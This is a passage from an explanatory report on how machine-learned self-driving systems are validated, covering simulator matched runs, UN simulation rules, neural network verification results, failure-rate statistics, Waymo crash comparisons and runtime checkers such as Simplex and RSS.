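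The most serious weakness is a blind spot that the simulator, the planner and the critic share. If a fleet's perception software labels people in wheelchairs as "other object", and all three models learn from those labels, the simulator will generate few wheelchair users who cross the road as pedestrians do. The planner will then get little training on such cases, and the critic won't flag it when the car passes too close. Every test result will look clean because all three models learned from the same wrong labels.

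Agreement between the models is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. If a planner mishandles one encounter in 1,000 and the critic independently overlooks one bad drive in ten, one encounter in 10,000 is both bad and unflagged. If both fail on the same people, that rate rises to one in 1,000. Waymo's world model also draws on general video from outside the company's logs, which should help. But the lidar stage relies on Waymo's own sensors, and Waymo does not say how much training data its critic shares with the driving software. Crash reports from other fleets, police records and human review of the raw video are better ways to find what the loop leaves out, because they come from outside it.

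### Matched runs and failure rates

Testers measure a simulator's accuracy by running the same encounter in simulation and in the real world. IAMTS's *A Comprehensive Approach for the Validation of Virtual Testing Toolchains* (2021), a best-practice guide from an international testing alliance, sets out a four-step method for validating simulation against physical tests. A first test for a world model is to give it the start of a real drive and the actions the car then took, and run the same detector on the recorded and generated frames. If the detector finds a pedestrian half a second earlier in the generated frames, the simulator makes braking too easy, even if the frames look realistic.

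Waymo could use the Santa Monica crash as a harder test of its world model by starting the model a few seconds before the child appeared and generating 1,000 continuations. The share in which a child runs out would show whether the model represents that danger at all. In those runs, the car's distance from the child at first detection and its speed at impact should be consistent with the real event. The recording of the crash must not have been in the training data, or the model might reproduce it.

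Matching failure rates is necessary but not enough. Suppose the real car and the simulated car each fail in 10 of 1,000 matched encounters, but never in the same ones. Their failure rates are identical and their outcomes match in 98 per cent of encounters, yet the simulator has reproduced none of the real failures. Testers therefore need to report how many real failures the simulator reproduced and how many failures occurred only in simulation.

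Fremont, Kim and colleagues made this kind of comparison in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), using a conventional simulator and a real self-driving car on a test track. More than 90 per cent of the cases that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track, but only about 60 per cent of those that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track. The number of track runs was small, but the study suggests that simulation is useful for choosing which cases to try on a track and less useful for measuring how often the car will fail.

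The choice of simulated drivers also affects the result. Cornelisse and colleagues found that it made a fourfold difference in collisions. Waymo's announcement of its World Model includes many demonstrations but no measurements of how closely the simulations match real drives.

Matched runs can also correct a biased simulator. Suppose the simulated car fails in 2 per cent of 100,000 difficult encounters, and testers repeat a random 500 of them on a track. The real car fails in 15 of the 500 and the simulated car in 12, with 11 failures in common. The corrected estimate is

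$$2.0\% + \frac{15 - 12}{500} = 2.6\%$$

The estimate that combines simulator results with the 500 track runs has a standard error of about 0.45 percentage points, compared with 0.76 for the track runs alone. Reaching the same precision without the simulator would take nearly three times as many track runs. The combined estimate does not rely on the assumption that the simulator is accurate.

This works because failures in the example are common. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a simulator reproduces at least 90 per cent of real failures, testers need 29 real failures, all of which the simulator must reproduce. If one encounter in 10,000 ends in failure, collecting 29 would take about 290,000 real encounters, roughly ten times as many as testing the car directly. Testers therefore have to provoke failures, using shorter warning distances or older software, and then argue that the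 simulator is as accurate in ordinary encounters. That argument is a judgement and the weakest part of most simulation evidence.

Each result also needs a stated range of validity, for example "adults crossing dry roads in daylight, at car speeds up to 25 mph". Runs with children or at night need separate matched tests. The software around the simulator can also cause errors. Guidance from the University of York calls for confidence in how well the developers built the simulator as well as in its sensor data, and reports that one off-the-shelf tool had many timing problems. If engineers have to alter the driving system to run it in simulation, they also have to justify using the results for the unaltered system.

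### What the UN rules require

The draft UN Regulation No. 185 on approving automated driving systems and the parallel Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 both cover simulation evidence. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that manufacturers must ensure their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria.

The most detailed account of those criteria comes from a simulation supplier, rFpro, and describes the draft GTR. According to London, in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, a manufacturer has to document:

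- what each simulation toolchain is for, and its limitations and assumptions
- the sources of uncertainty, with numerical estimates of the error
- the results of validation tests, with an explanation of any difference between simulated and real results

A late amendment proposal to the GTR, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), would put the duty to document scope and limitations in a separate paragraph. The draft requires the quality of the simulation to be proportionate to the risk that depends on it, but sets no minimum fidelity.

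World models meet these requirements less easily than conventional simulators. London describes how rFpro validates its fog, lighting and camera models separately and records the range over which each is valid. A world model generates the whole scene with one network, so it has no separate fog model to validate. Its developer has to test the output under each condition to find the range over which it is valid, and repeat the tests after retraining.

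Manufacturers cannot rely on simulation alone under either text. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes paragraph 8.3.2.1.2 of the regulation, under which assessors check whether virtual, track and real-world results together cover enough to support the safety case. The manufacturer must state the method, metrics and targets it used to judge coverage of the operational design domain. Real miles remain the best source for how often each kind of encounter occurs. Foretellix, which sells tools for measuring coverage, concludes that miles driven are not evidence, but the paragraphs it quotes don't support so strong a claim.

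Sidley notes that under the draft GTR, authorities may check the manufacturer's evidence by asking for demonstrations, audits or further tests. These confirmatory tests may also be virtual, as long as they stay within what the toolchain can do, according to the European Commission's *ADS* (2026), an explanatory text proposed for Regulation No. 185. Tests run in the manufacturer's own world model would have the same gaps as the model, so an authority has good reason to run at least some of them on a track.

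In November 2026, the UN's vehicle forum received a guidance document on applying both texts, and its experts have listed testing and credibility among the subjects for a second phase of work. GlobalAutoRegs records that separate talks on letting virtual tests replace physical ones in other vehicle regulations have yet to resolve credibility levels, uncertainties, safety margins and the qualifications assessors would need.

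## What can be proved, tested or measured for each kind of model

A planner can pass a million simulated encounters and still fail in one that was not simulated. Formal verification can prove that a property holds for every input in a defined set, but so far it works only for fairly small networks and properties that can be written as formulas. For everything else, assessors have to count failures in tests or on the road.

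### Bounds through a tiny network

A verifier takes a network with fixed parameters, a set of inputs, and a property that the output must have for every input in the set. It returns a proof, a counterexample, or no answer if time runs out.

Take a toy network that decides how hard a car brakes behind another. The input $x_1$ is how many metres the gap falls short of the desired gap, and $x_2$ is the closing speed in metres per second. The network has two hidden neurons with the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

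$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2$$

The output $y$ is the braking in metres per second squared. The engineers want to prove that the car brakes at 1 metre per second squared or more whenever $x_1$ is between 2 and 4 and $x_2$ is between 1 and 3.

The simplest method calculates an interval for each neuron, layer by layer. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ lies between 3 and 7, and so does $h_1$. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −1 and 3, so $h_2$ lies between 0 and 3. The output therefore lies between $3 - 3 = 0$ and $7 - 0 = 7$. A lower limit of 0 proves nothing useful, but it doesn't show that the network is wrong, because the output could reach 0 only if $x_1$ were 2 in one neuron and 4 in the other, which is impossible.

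Linear bounds keep track of that dependence. For any $z$ between −1 and 3, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is never above the straight line $0.75(z+1)$. Replacing $h_2$ with this line gives

$$y \;\ge\; (x_1 + x_2) - 0.75\,(x_1 - x_2 + 1) \;=\; 0.25\,x_1 + 1.75\,x_2 - 0.75 \;\ge\; 1.5$$

and the property holds. If the engineers had asked for 1.8, the verifier could have split the problem in two. Where $x_1 \ge x_2$, the output is $2x_2$, which is at least 2. Where $x_1 < x_2$, the neuron $h_2$ is zero and the output is $x_1 + x_2$, which is at least 3. The car always brakes at 2 or more.

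Splitting into cases makes large networks hard to verify. Each neuron whose output could be either positive or zero may double the number of cases, so 50 such neurons could produce about $10^{15}$. Good verifiers use tight linear bounds to rule out most cases early, but no known method avoids this growth in the worst case.

### What verifiers solved in 2026

Developers of neural network verification tools compete every year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with splitting and runs on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, which its team built in two months with an AI coding tool, settled 3,108.

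Progress has been fast where a network has few inputs. One benchmark uses networks with about 13,000 parameters and five inputs that advise pilots how to avoid collisions. Its 186 problems originally took between seconds and days each, and some never finished. Three tools now settle all of them within a limit of about two minutes per problem. The benchmarks closest to driving gave mixed results:

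| Benchmark | What the verifier has to show | Winner's result |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified YOLO object detector, 52 × 52 pixels | At least one box still finds the object after small pixel changes | 66 of 72 proved, 6 unsettled |
| Traffic sign classifiers, 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 pixels | The sign keeps its class after small pixel changes | None of 45 proved, 36 counterexamples |
| Indoor object classifiers for robots | The object keeps its class after a tiny camera movement | 93 of 100 proved, 6 counterexamples |
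| Adaptive cruise control (extended track) | Conditions on a controller | 34 of 50 proved, 16 counterexamples |

One of the classifiers identified the sign correctly in 96 per cent of German test images, but no tool could prove for any of the chosen images that small changes to the image would leave the classifier's output the same.

These networks are far smaller than deployed driving models. The YOLO benchmark's image consists of about 8,000 numbers, while a single full-HD camera image has over six million. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super takes up to 28 images at once and has about 34 billion parameters, compared with 138 million for the largest network in the competition. The winner proved all 18 properties of that network, but some of them allowed only a single pixel to change. Parameter count is at best a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify, because the difficulty also depends on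 how much of the input may vary.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but the network loses some accuracy. In one benchmark, a classifier trained to withstand changes of 2 brightness levels out of 255 was right on 84 per cent of test images, and the verifier could certify 66 per cent. The same design trained to withstand 8 levels was right on only 57 per cent.

Verifiers are software and can be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or unsupported by a valid counterexample. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, one tool reported proofs for all 200 problems, while the overall winner reported 123. That benchmark contains few false statements, so it is unlikely to reveal a tool that reports proofs too readily, and the same tool made ten errors elsewhere. An assessor should ask for confirmation from a second tool,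 or for a proof that a separate program can check.

Rounding also complicates proofs. On the 50 cruise-control problems, the winning tool reported 34 proofs and two other tools reported 17 counterexamples each, so at least one problem got both answers. This is probably because the organisers accept a counterexample whose output meets the condition to within 0.0001, without treating the conflicting proof as wrong. The chip in a car rounds in its own way, so a proof about the original network may not hold for the compressed version that runs in the car.

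### Writing down what to prove

Faster tools will keep making larger networks easier to verify, but they can't check a requirement that nobody can specify formally. The car needs a trained detector because nobody can write down which of all possible images contain a pedestrian. For the same reason, "detects every pedestrian" can't be written as a formula over pixels.

Verifiers therefore prove only that a correct answer on one particular image stays correct under small changes to that image. The proof does not cover the next pedestrian, and it gives very little assurance about the same pedestrian a moment later. The camera movements in the robot benchmark are around a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 17 mph covers in about 1.3 millionths of a second.

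A generative network can provide a more meaningful set of inputs. In another benchmark described by Ladner and colleagues, one network turns a distance and four random numbers into an image of a vehicle at that distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier can check the estimate for every distance and every random number within small ranges. The winner settled 20 of 21 such problems, proving 8 and finding counterexamples for 12. Each proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so its relevance to real driving depends on how realistic those images are.

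A planner that receives object positions is easier to specify. The rule "stay 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds of travel behind the car ahead" is simply

$$D \;\ge\; 10 + 1.4\,v$$

where $D$ is the gap in metres and $v$ is the car's own speed in metres per second. The remaining obstacle is the size of the network and the number of road users around the car. But the proof takes the positions as given. If the detector leaves a child off the list, the proof remains valid and the car may still hit the child. Some requirements on planners have no formula either, such as driving with appropriate caution past a school.

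### Proofs over several seconds

Closed-loop reachability follows the whole sequence of actions that a planner's safety requirement covers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition in which four tools worked on 12 closed-loop reachability benchmarks. One is a cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons. The car starts 79 to 100 metres behind another, both travelling at a little over 30 metres per second, and the car ahead suddenly slows. The task is to prove that the distance rule above holds for the next five seconds.

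The tool starts with the set of all permitted positions and speeds. It computes the set of accelerations the network could output for them, then uses the equations of motion to compute the set of possible positions and speeds a tenth of a second later. It repeats this for 50 rounds, and the proof succeeds if none of the sets contains a gap that is too small. Each round slightly overestimates the set. If the overestimate is 5 per cent a round, the last set is about 11 times as wide as it should be, and the proof may fail for a safe controller.

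GigaFlow's policy has six million parameters, far more than this controller. A proof would also need an assumption about how other road users move. A pedestrian who can walk in any direction at 2 metres per second could be anywhere in a circle 20 metres across after five seconds. A planner that had to avoid the whole circle could rarely drive past anyone on a pavement.

### Proofs and samples for generative planners

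A verifier can handle a sampled output by treating the random numbers as extra inputs, as in the benchmark with generated vehicle images. The 128 random numbers behind each *Alpamayo-R1* path come from a normal distribution, which has no upper or lower limit, so the proof would have to leave out extreme draws. Limiting each number to between −5.8 and 5.8 would exclude fewer than one plan in a million. The verifier would still have to track the full set of possible values through ten passes of the decoder, which sits behind a large vision-language model. No benchmark in the competition is nearly that complex. Fixing the random numbers in advance would remove those 128 inputs, but the camera images would remain.

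Statistical methods scale better because they only need to run the model. NNV, a competition tool, switches to conformal prediction for larger networks, which gives a probabilistic guarantee instead of a proof. For a generative planner, an assessor can sample many paths in each of many scenes and count the unsafe ones.

### How many trials without a failure

Suppose a car fails in each encounter with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that it passes $n$ encounters in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a failure rate of $p$ or more with 95 per cent confidence, testers need enough encounters to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

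$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln 20}{p} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{p}$$

For the budget of $10^{-4}$, this gives the 30,000 encounters of the black-box test. The testers need about 47,000 encounters if they plan in advance to allow one failure, and about 63,000 if they plan to allow two.

A car that only just meets the requirement will nearly always fail this test. A car that fails half as often as permitted has a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a failure. The chance rises to 74 per cent for a car that fails a tenth as often as permitted. Developers therefore need either a car that fails far less often than permitted or a much longer test that allows some failures.

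The calculation assumes that the test encounters occur in the same proportions as on the road and that the software doesn't change during testing. After an update, it is unclear how much of the earlier evidence still counts. The calculation also assumes a single attempt. A car exactly at the limit has a 1 in 20 chance of passing each attempt. If its developers make an ineffective fix after each failure and start again, the car has about an even chance of passing within 14 attempts. The test report should therefore list the failed attempts as well as the final pass.

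*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, applies the same arithmetic to traffic deaths. The US rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was lower. That would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years of driving day and night at 25 mph.

That distance no longer looks impossible, since Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This doesn't complete the test, because the rule requires no deaths and one unchanged system. Waymo says it still has too few miles to judge fatal crashes separately. At the 2016 rate, about three deaths would be expected over Waymo's mileage, so even a large reduction would be hard to distinguish from luck.

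### Testing dangerous encounters more often

Rare-event sampling reduces the number of trials by choosing dangerous encounters more often than they occur and correcting for it afterwards. If $f(x)$ is how often encounter $x$ occurs on the road and $g(x)$ is how often the testers choose it, the estimated failure rate over $n$ trials is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{failure in } x_i]\;\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}$$

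Suppose that one pedestrian encounter in 1,000 is a very late step-out, and that the car crashes in 10 per cent of those and in no others. Its true failure rate is then $10^{-4}$ per encounter. Testers who sample encounters at their natural frequency need about a million to see 100 crashes, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about 10 per cent. If they make half of the encounters late step-outs, they need only 2,000 to see about 100 crashes. Late step-outs are then 500 times as frequent as they are naturally, so each crash gets a weight of 1/500, or 0.002, and the estimated failure rate is $100 \times 0.002 / 2{,}000 = 10^{-4}$.

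As with generated scenes, $f$ has to come from road data. The saving also depends on knowing where the car fails. Suppose the car also crashes in one ordinary encounter in 5,000, for a reason nobody suspected. Its true failure rate is then three times the estimate, but there is an 82 per cent chance that the 1,000 ordinary encounters in the test include no such crash. If one does appear, it has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate about elevenfold. A jump like that is a sign that the testers concentrated on the wrong encounters. This testing is usually done in simulation, so the estimate also depends on the simulator's credibility.

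Rare-event sampling is unnecessary when a planner fails often. *TeraSim* (2025) tested the planning software of Autoware, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 episodes of simulated natural traffic. With perfect information about nearby objects and traffic lights, the planner crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as the human average that the paper cites. A planner would have to drive about 1.6 million miles without a crash to show that it matches that average.

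### The road record

Waymo publishes the largest comparison of driverless cars with human drivers. These are its figures for all 271.3 million miles, whoever was at fault:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

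The serious-injury row is based on about three Waymo crashes, against 58 expected from human drivers. Three crashes are compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 over the same distance. If the benchmark is exact, the reduction is between 85 and 99 per cent. The reduction also varies with the type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while the benchmark predicts 404, and 7 with pedestrians instead of 93. It had 88 front-to-rear crashes instead of 169, a reduction of only 48 per cent.

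The benchmark comes from police-reported crashes and traffic volumes in the counties where Waymo operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo assumes that 32 per cent of human injury crashes go unreported and adds them to the benchmark. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the US, reaches a similar conclusion. The researchers used the operators' crash descriptions to judge whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. Its rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 per cent (interval 60 to 75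 per cent). There are often too few crashes of a single type to draw firm conclusions. With three cyclist crashes, for example, Waymo's rate could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.7 times the human rate.

The choice of benchmark matters most in San Francisco. Waymo uses a benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers there. Teoh and colleagues calculate 1.27, but their figure covers a wider area and an earlier period and is not adjusted for unreported crashes. Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes than its benchmark in the city, while the institute's figures imply about 76 per cent fewer, and 35 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes of all kinds. Both sources show fewer crashes for Waymo, but anyone quoting a single percentage should say which benchmark it uses.

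Driverless cars also often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the mix of crashes, which requires no mileage data, so it could include every operator's reports. Among fairly serious crashes, 28 per cent of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66 per cent for human drivers. When the driverless car had passengers, the share was 44 per cent, so empty cars explain about 42 per cent of the gap. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which they deployed fell by just as much.

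Jang also found that crashes while turning across another vehicle's path, and crashes involving no other vehicle, made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. For every 100 rear-end crashes in which another vehicle hit the driverless car, there were about 12 in which the driverless car hit the other vehicle. Jang relied on damage records for the rear-end result because operators write the crash descriptions, and a language model that read them identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the contact damage showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. Waymo accounted for 79 per cent of the driverless crashes even under the wider of two definitions, so the study is not a broad survey of the industry.

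The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that a car drives as well as an attentive person. Quartz (2026) also reports criticism that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. On present evidence, its service has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the streets where it operates. That finding doesn't carry over to freeways, snow or another company's cars.

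The crash comparison also can't show which kind of model is responsible for the low crash rate. Waymo combines cameras, lidar and radar with detailed maps, several large models and a separate layer that checks each trajectory, and staff can assist the cars remotely. The low crash rate reflects this whole system on the roads Waymo chose, and the company pools its software releases in the comparison.

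Measuring one component's effect on crashes would take a very large controlled comparison. Suppose a new planner cut injury crashes by a fifth from the present 0.67 per million miles. Waymo would need about 530 million miles with each version, nearly four times its record, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the reduction at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Developers therefore have to compare kinds of model through component and closed-loop tests, and use road data to check the whole system and learn how often each kind of encounter occurs.

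| Kind of model | Proof | Component test | Closed-loop test | Road data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised detector | Small pixel changes, in small networks | Missed encounters in labelled sequences | Shows whether misses delay braking | Missed objects, if people review recordings |
| Motion predictor | Simple limits, such as a maximum forecast speed | Probabilities compared with recorded paths | Shows whether forecasts improve the plan | What road users did next |
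| Imitation-trained planner | Distance rules, in small networks with known object positions | Distance from the human path, a weak guide | Main evidence | Crashes and near misses of the whole system |
| Reinforcement-learned planner | Distance rules over a few seconds, for small controllers | Checks of the reward and of single decisions | Main evidence, with a second simulator | Crashes and near misses of the whole system |
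| Generative planner or VLA | Out of reach at current sizes | Many sampled paths in each of many scenes | Main evidence, with the shipped sampling settings | Crashes and near misses of the whole system |
| World model used as a simulator | No formula for realism | Detector results on generated and recorded frames | Matched runs against a real car | Frequency of encounters, and failures to reproduce |

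## Bounding a model with checks and backups

Nobody can yet prove that a planner with millions of parameters is safe, and showing through testing that it meets the required failure rate takes an enormous number of encounters. Many developers therefore put a simpler component, called a runtime checker, between the model and the car's controls. The checker can reject or replace the model's output while the car drives, so part of the safety argument can rest on the checker instead of the model.

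### Proposer, checker and fallback

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the arrangement as a doer, a checker and a fallback. The doer is typically a machine-learned channel that turns sensor data into a proposed path. The checker evaluates the path, and a selector then approves it, rejects it or switches to a fallback that keeps the remaining risk as low as possible. Control engineers have long used a similar design called Simplex. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes Simplex as a high-performance controller paired with a verified baseline controller that takes over when safety is threatened.

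Checking a plan usually takes much less work than finding one, and MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL) uses this difference in a design called certified control. For the planner that keeps postponing its braking for a pedestrian, a checker needs only a few lines of arithmetic to reject the seventh plan, the first that would not stop the car in time. The car then carries out the rest of the sixth plan, which is to brake, and stops about 0.6 metres short of the pedestrian.

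ISO 26262 lets engineers use such a design to relax the demands on the model through ASIL decomposition, in which redundant components share a safety requirement. For instance, an ASIL D requirement can become ASIL D for the checker and ordinary quality management for the model. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) links decomposition to the independence and diversity of the components. Fraunhofer's *Architectures for Safe Automated Driving* (2024) previews an industry working group's comparison of designs for cars that let the driver look away. The group rated designs with a doer, a checker and a fallback as the most suitable, partly because they make decomposition easier, but found it hard to keep the components independent enough.

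The model is exempt from the strict requirement only for hazards that the checker covers. If the checker tests for collisions but not for red lights, the model is still safety-critical at every signalled junction. It is also safety-critical if it can override the checker. To find such gaps, an assessor can ask whether the car could hurt someone if an adversary who knew the whole design chose the model's outputs.

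The fallback is safety-critical too. In an assisted car, the driver can be the fallback, so the system may sound an alert and switch off. A driverless car has nobody to hand over to, so it needs a backup system that can keep driving, at least for a short time.

### What to check, with whose eyes, and what to do next

A checker can examine the proposed path, as in the braking example. It can also examine the model's internal activations or check whether the sensor data resemble the training data. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) allows for a monitor that reads either the outputs or the activations of a neural controller.

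The designer also has to decide how the checker detects objects on the road. Using the model's own list of objects is cheap, but the checker will then miss any pedestrian missing from that list. A separate perception system costs more and will sometimes disagree with the first for harmless reasons. A cruder option is to look for lidar returns anywhere in the planned path, without identifying the object. That would catch a pedestrian the detector could not classify, but it might also stop the car for a cloud of steam. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) describe the runtime monitor, sensor hardware and low-level controls in certified control as a small trusted base. They add that the complex perception in current cars is an obstacle to verifying such a system.

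After the checker rejects a plan, the car can finish the last accepted plan, try the model's next candidate, follow a path from a second planner, or brake. Finishing the last accepted plan works only if every accepted plan ends in a safe stop and road conditions still match the checker's assumptions. The designer must also specify when the model may take over again. If the rule returns control too soon, the car may alternate between two controllers.

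The AI controller and the safety functions also need to be separated inside the computer. The Simplex design above runs them in isolated virtual machines, so that a crash in one need not bring down the other. Its developers warn that the delay between the two must be known precisely. At 20 metres a second, a vehicle travels another metre during 50 milliseconds of extra delay.

### The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety distance

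The best-known set of rules for such a checker is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set it out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS formalises five common-sense rules, such as not hitting the car in front, not cutting in recklessly and taking care where visibility is limited. Provided its assumptions hold, RSS guarantees that the car will not cause a crash. The car can still be in one, because a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop others from hitting it.

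For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe gap is

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2a_{\text{own}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{lead}}}$$

or zero if the result is negative. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate by up to $a_{\text{acc}}$ during that time, and afterwards it brakes at $a_{\text{own}}$ or harder. The front car brakes no harder than $a_{\text{lead}}$.

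Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres a second (45 mph), the response time is 0.5 seconds, and the three accelerations are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. In the worst case, the rear car covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres a second before it brakes. It needs another 55.1 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 25 metres. The gap must be at least $10.25 + 55.1 - 25 \approx 40.4$ metres, close to the 40 metres given by the two-second rule that many drivers learn.

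When the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must start braking within the response time and keep braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof is by induction. A collision can't happen without the gap first becoming unsafe, and at that moment there is still just enough room to stop. With several cars nearby, the checker calculates an acceleration limit for each one and applies the strictest, so it doesn't have to consider every combination of movements. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a machine-checked proof that cars obeying the rule do not collide along the lane, and a way to transfer the proof to working code.

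The result depends heavily on the assumed numbers:

| Change to the example | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Rear car can brake at 8 instead of 4 | 12.8 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 instead of 8 | 45.4 m |
| Response takes 1 second | 56.5 m |
| Rear car can brake at only 3 | 58.8 m |
| Front car could stop instantly | 65.4 m |

If the car keeps a 40.4-metre gap on a wet road where it can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, the worst case is a collision at 10.5 metres per second, or about 23 mph. The proof is still correct, but it assumes harder braking than the wet road allows.

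Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, make this their main objection. Intel, Mobileye's owner at the time, funded the work. A car does not know how well the vehicle ahead can brake, and it may not know its own grip either, because brakes fade and patches of ice are local. Their calculated minimum gap for two cars travelling at 25 metres a second ranges from 1.4 to 727 metres, depending on how hard each can brake. Setting every parameter to its worst value would keep cars more than half a kilometre apart even on a dry summer day.

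Koopman and colleagues also found that the original formula can miss a collision. It compares only where the two vehicles come to rest, which is enough when the one behind has the weaker brakes. But if a fast car with good brakes comes up behind a slow lorry with poor ones, the car can hit the lorry before either stops, even though its calculated stopping point is behind the lorry's. They added a term for this case. To deal with the uncertainty, they propose dividing the operational design domain into many small parts, such as flat dry motorway or icy hill, and proving safety within each. It remains uncertain whether the car has picked the right part.

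Hidden pedestrians raise the same problem. If a child could appear 3 metres ahead at any moment, a car that responds in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared could pass a row of parked cars at no more than 11 mph. Koopman and colleagues point out that assuming every parked car hides a child would cause gridlock. They suggest varying the expected risk with the context, so that the car slows sharply when a ball rolls into the road. RSS can enforce whatever assumption the designers make about such a street, but they still have to make one, and a robotaxi's speed past a school queue depends on it.

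### Shields and out-of-distribution monitors

A shield checks each action of a policy trained by reinforcement learning (RL) and blocks any that would leave the car without a safe way to continue. If the shield uses the following-distance rule, the policy may choose freely while the gap is above the minimum. When the gap is below the minimum and the response time has passed, the shield allows only sufficiently hard braking. A shield therefore constrains every action, unlike a limit on the expected number of collisions, which constrains only the average.

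If engineers add the shield only after training, its interventions can put the car in situations the policy rarely encountered in training. If the shield is active during training, the policy can come to depend on it, for example by approaching queues too fast because the shield always brakes. Penalising each intervention discourages this, and a simulated test with the shield switched off shows how much the policy depends on it.

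A shield that looks only a few seconds ahead can also approve a step that causes problems later. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* notes that existing filters concentrate on collisions, road boundaries and whether a manoeuvre is feasible. The framework adds a check on whether a command still allows the vehicle to complete its route and avoid restricted areas.

Out-of-distribution monitors check the input instead. They estimate how much the current scene differs from the training data and raise an alarm when the difference is large. However, an unfamiliar scene isn't necessarily dangerous, and a familiar-looking one may contain a pedestrian the detector misses.

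Yatbaz and colleagues tested a closely related kind of monitor, for missed road users. Their best version had a 95 per cent detection rate and a 76 per cent false-alarm rate, so it would have raised roughly 860 correct alarms and 3,900 false ones in their test. A car that slowed down at every alarm would slow down in nearly four frames out of five. Requiring several alarms in a row would help only if the false ones were brief. Such a monitor may be good enough for choosing recordings for people to review, but it isn't good enough for deciding when to brake.

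Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a checker is good enough. Salako and Muhammad give an invented log in which a checker makes 50,000 decisions, with two needless interventions and two missed dangers, for an accuracy of 99.992 per cent. But at ten decisions a second, the log covers less than an hour and a half, so the car would intervene needlessly about every 40 minutes. The misses could be even worse, because if only four of the proposals were dangerous, the checker let half of them through.

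An assessor therefore needs to know both error rates and how many dangerous proposals the checker faced. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the checker misses at most 1 per cent of dangerous proposals, testers need to give it about 300 of them, and it must catch every one. A good planner rarely produces dangerous proposals, so testers have to create them deliberately. Salako and Muhammad also show that if a log records failures without their type, even an analyst who tries to be cautious can dangerously overestimate a checker's reliability.

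If the checker allows a plan, the next few seconds usually show whether that was right. The log is harder to label when the checker brakes and nothing happens, because the braking may have prevented a crash or been pointless. Somebody has to simulate what would have happened without the braking, and the result depends on how the simulator's road users behave.

### Designs on the road

Waymo's checker is more complex than the textbook pattern. Waymo describes an independent, AI-based layer that tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a "hard backstop". Its cars also produce explicit lists of objects and road features inside the larger model, and Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents these lists as a way to validate the driving while the car is moving.

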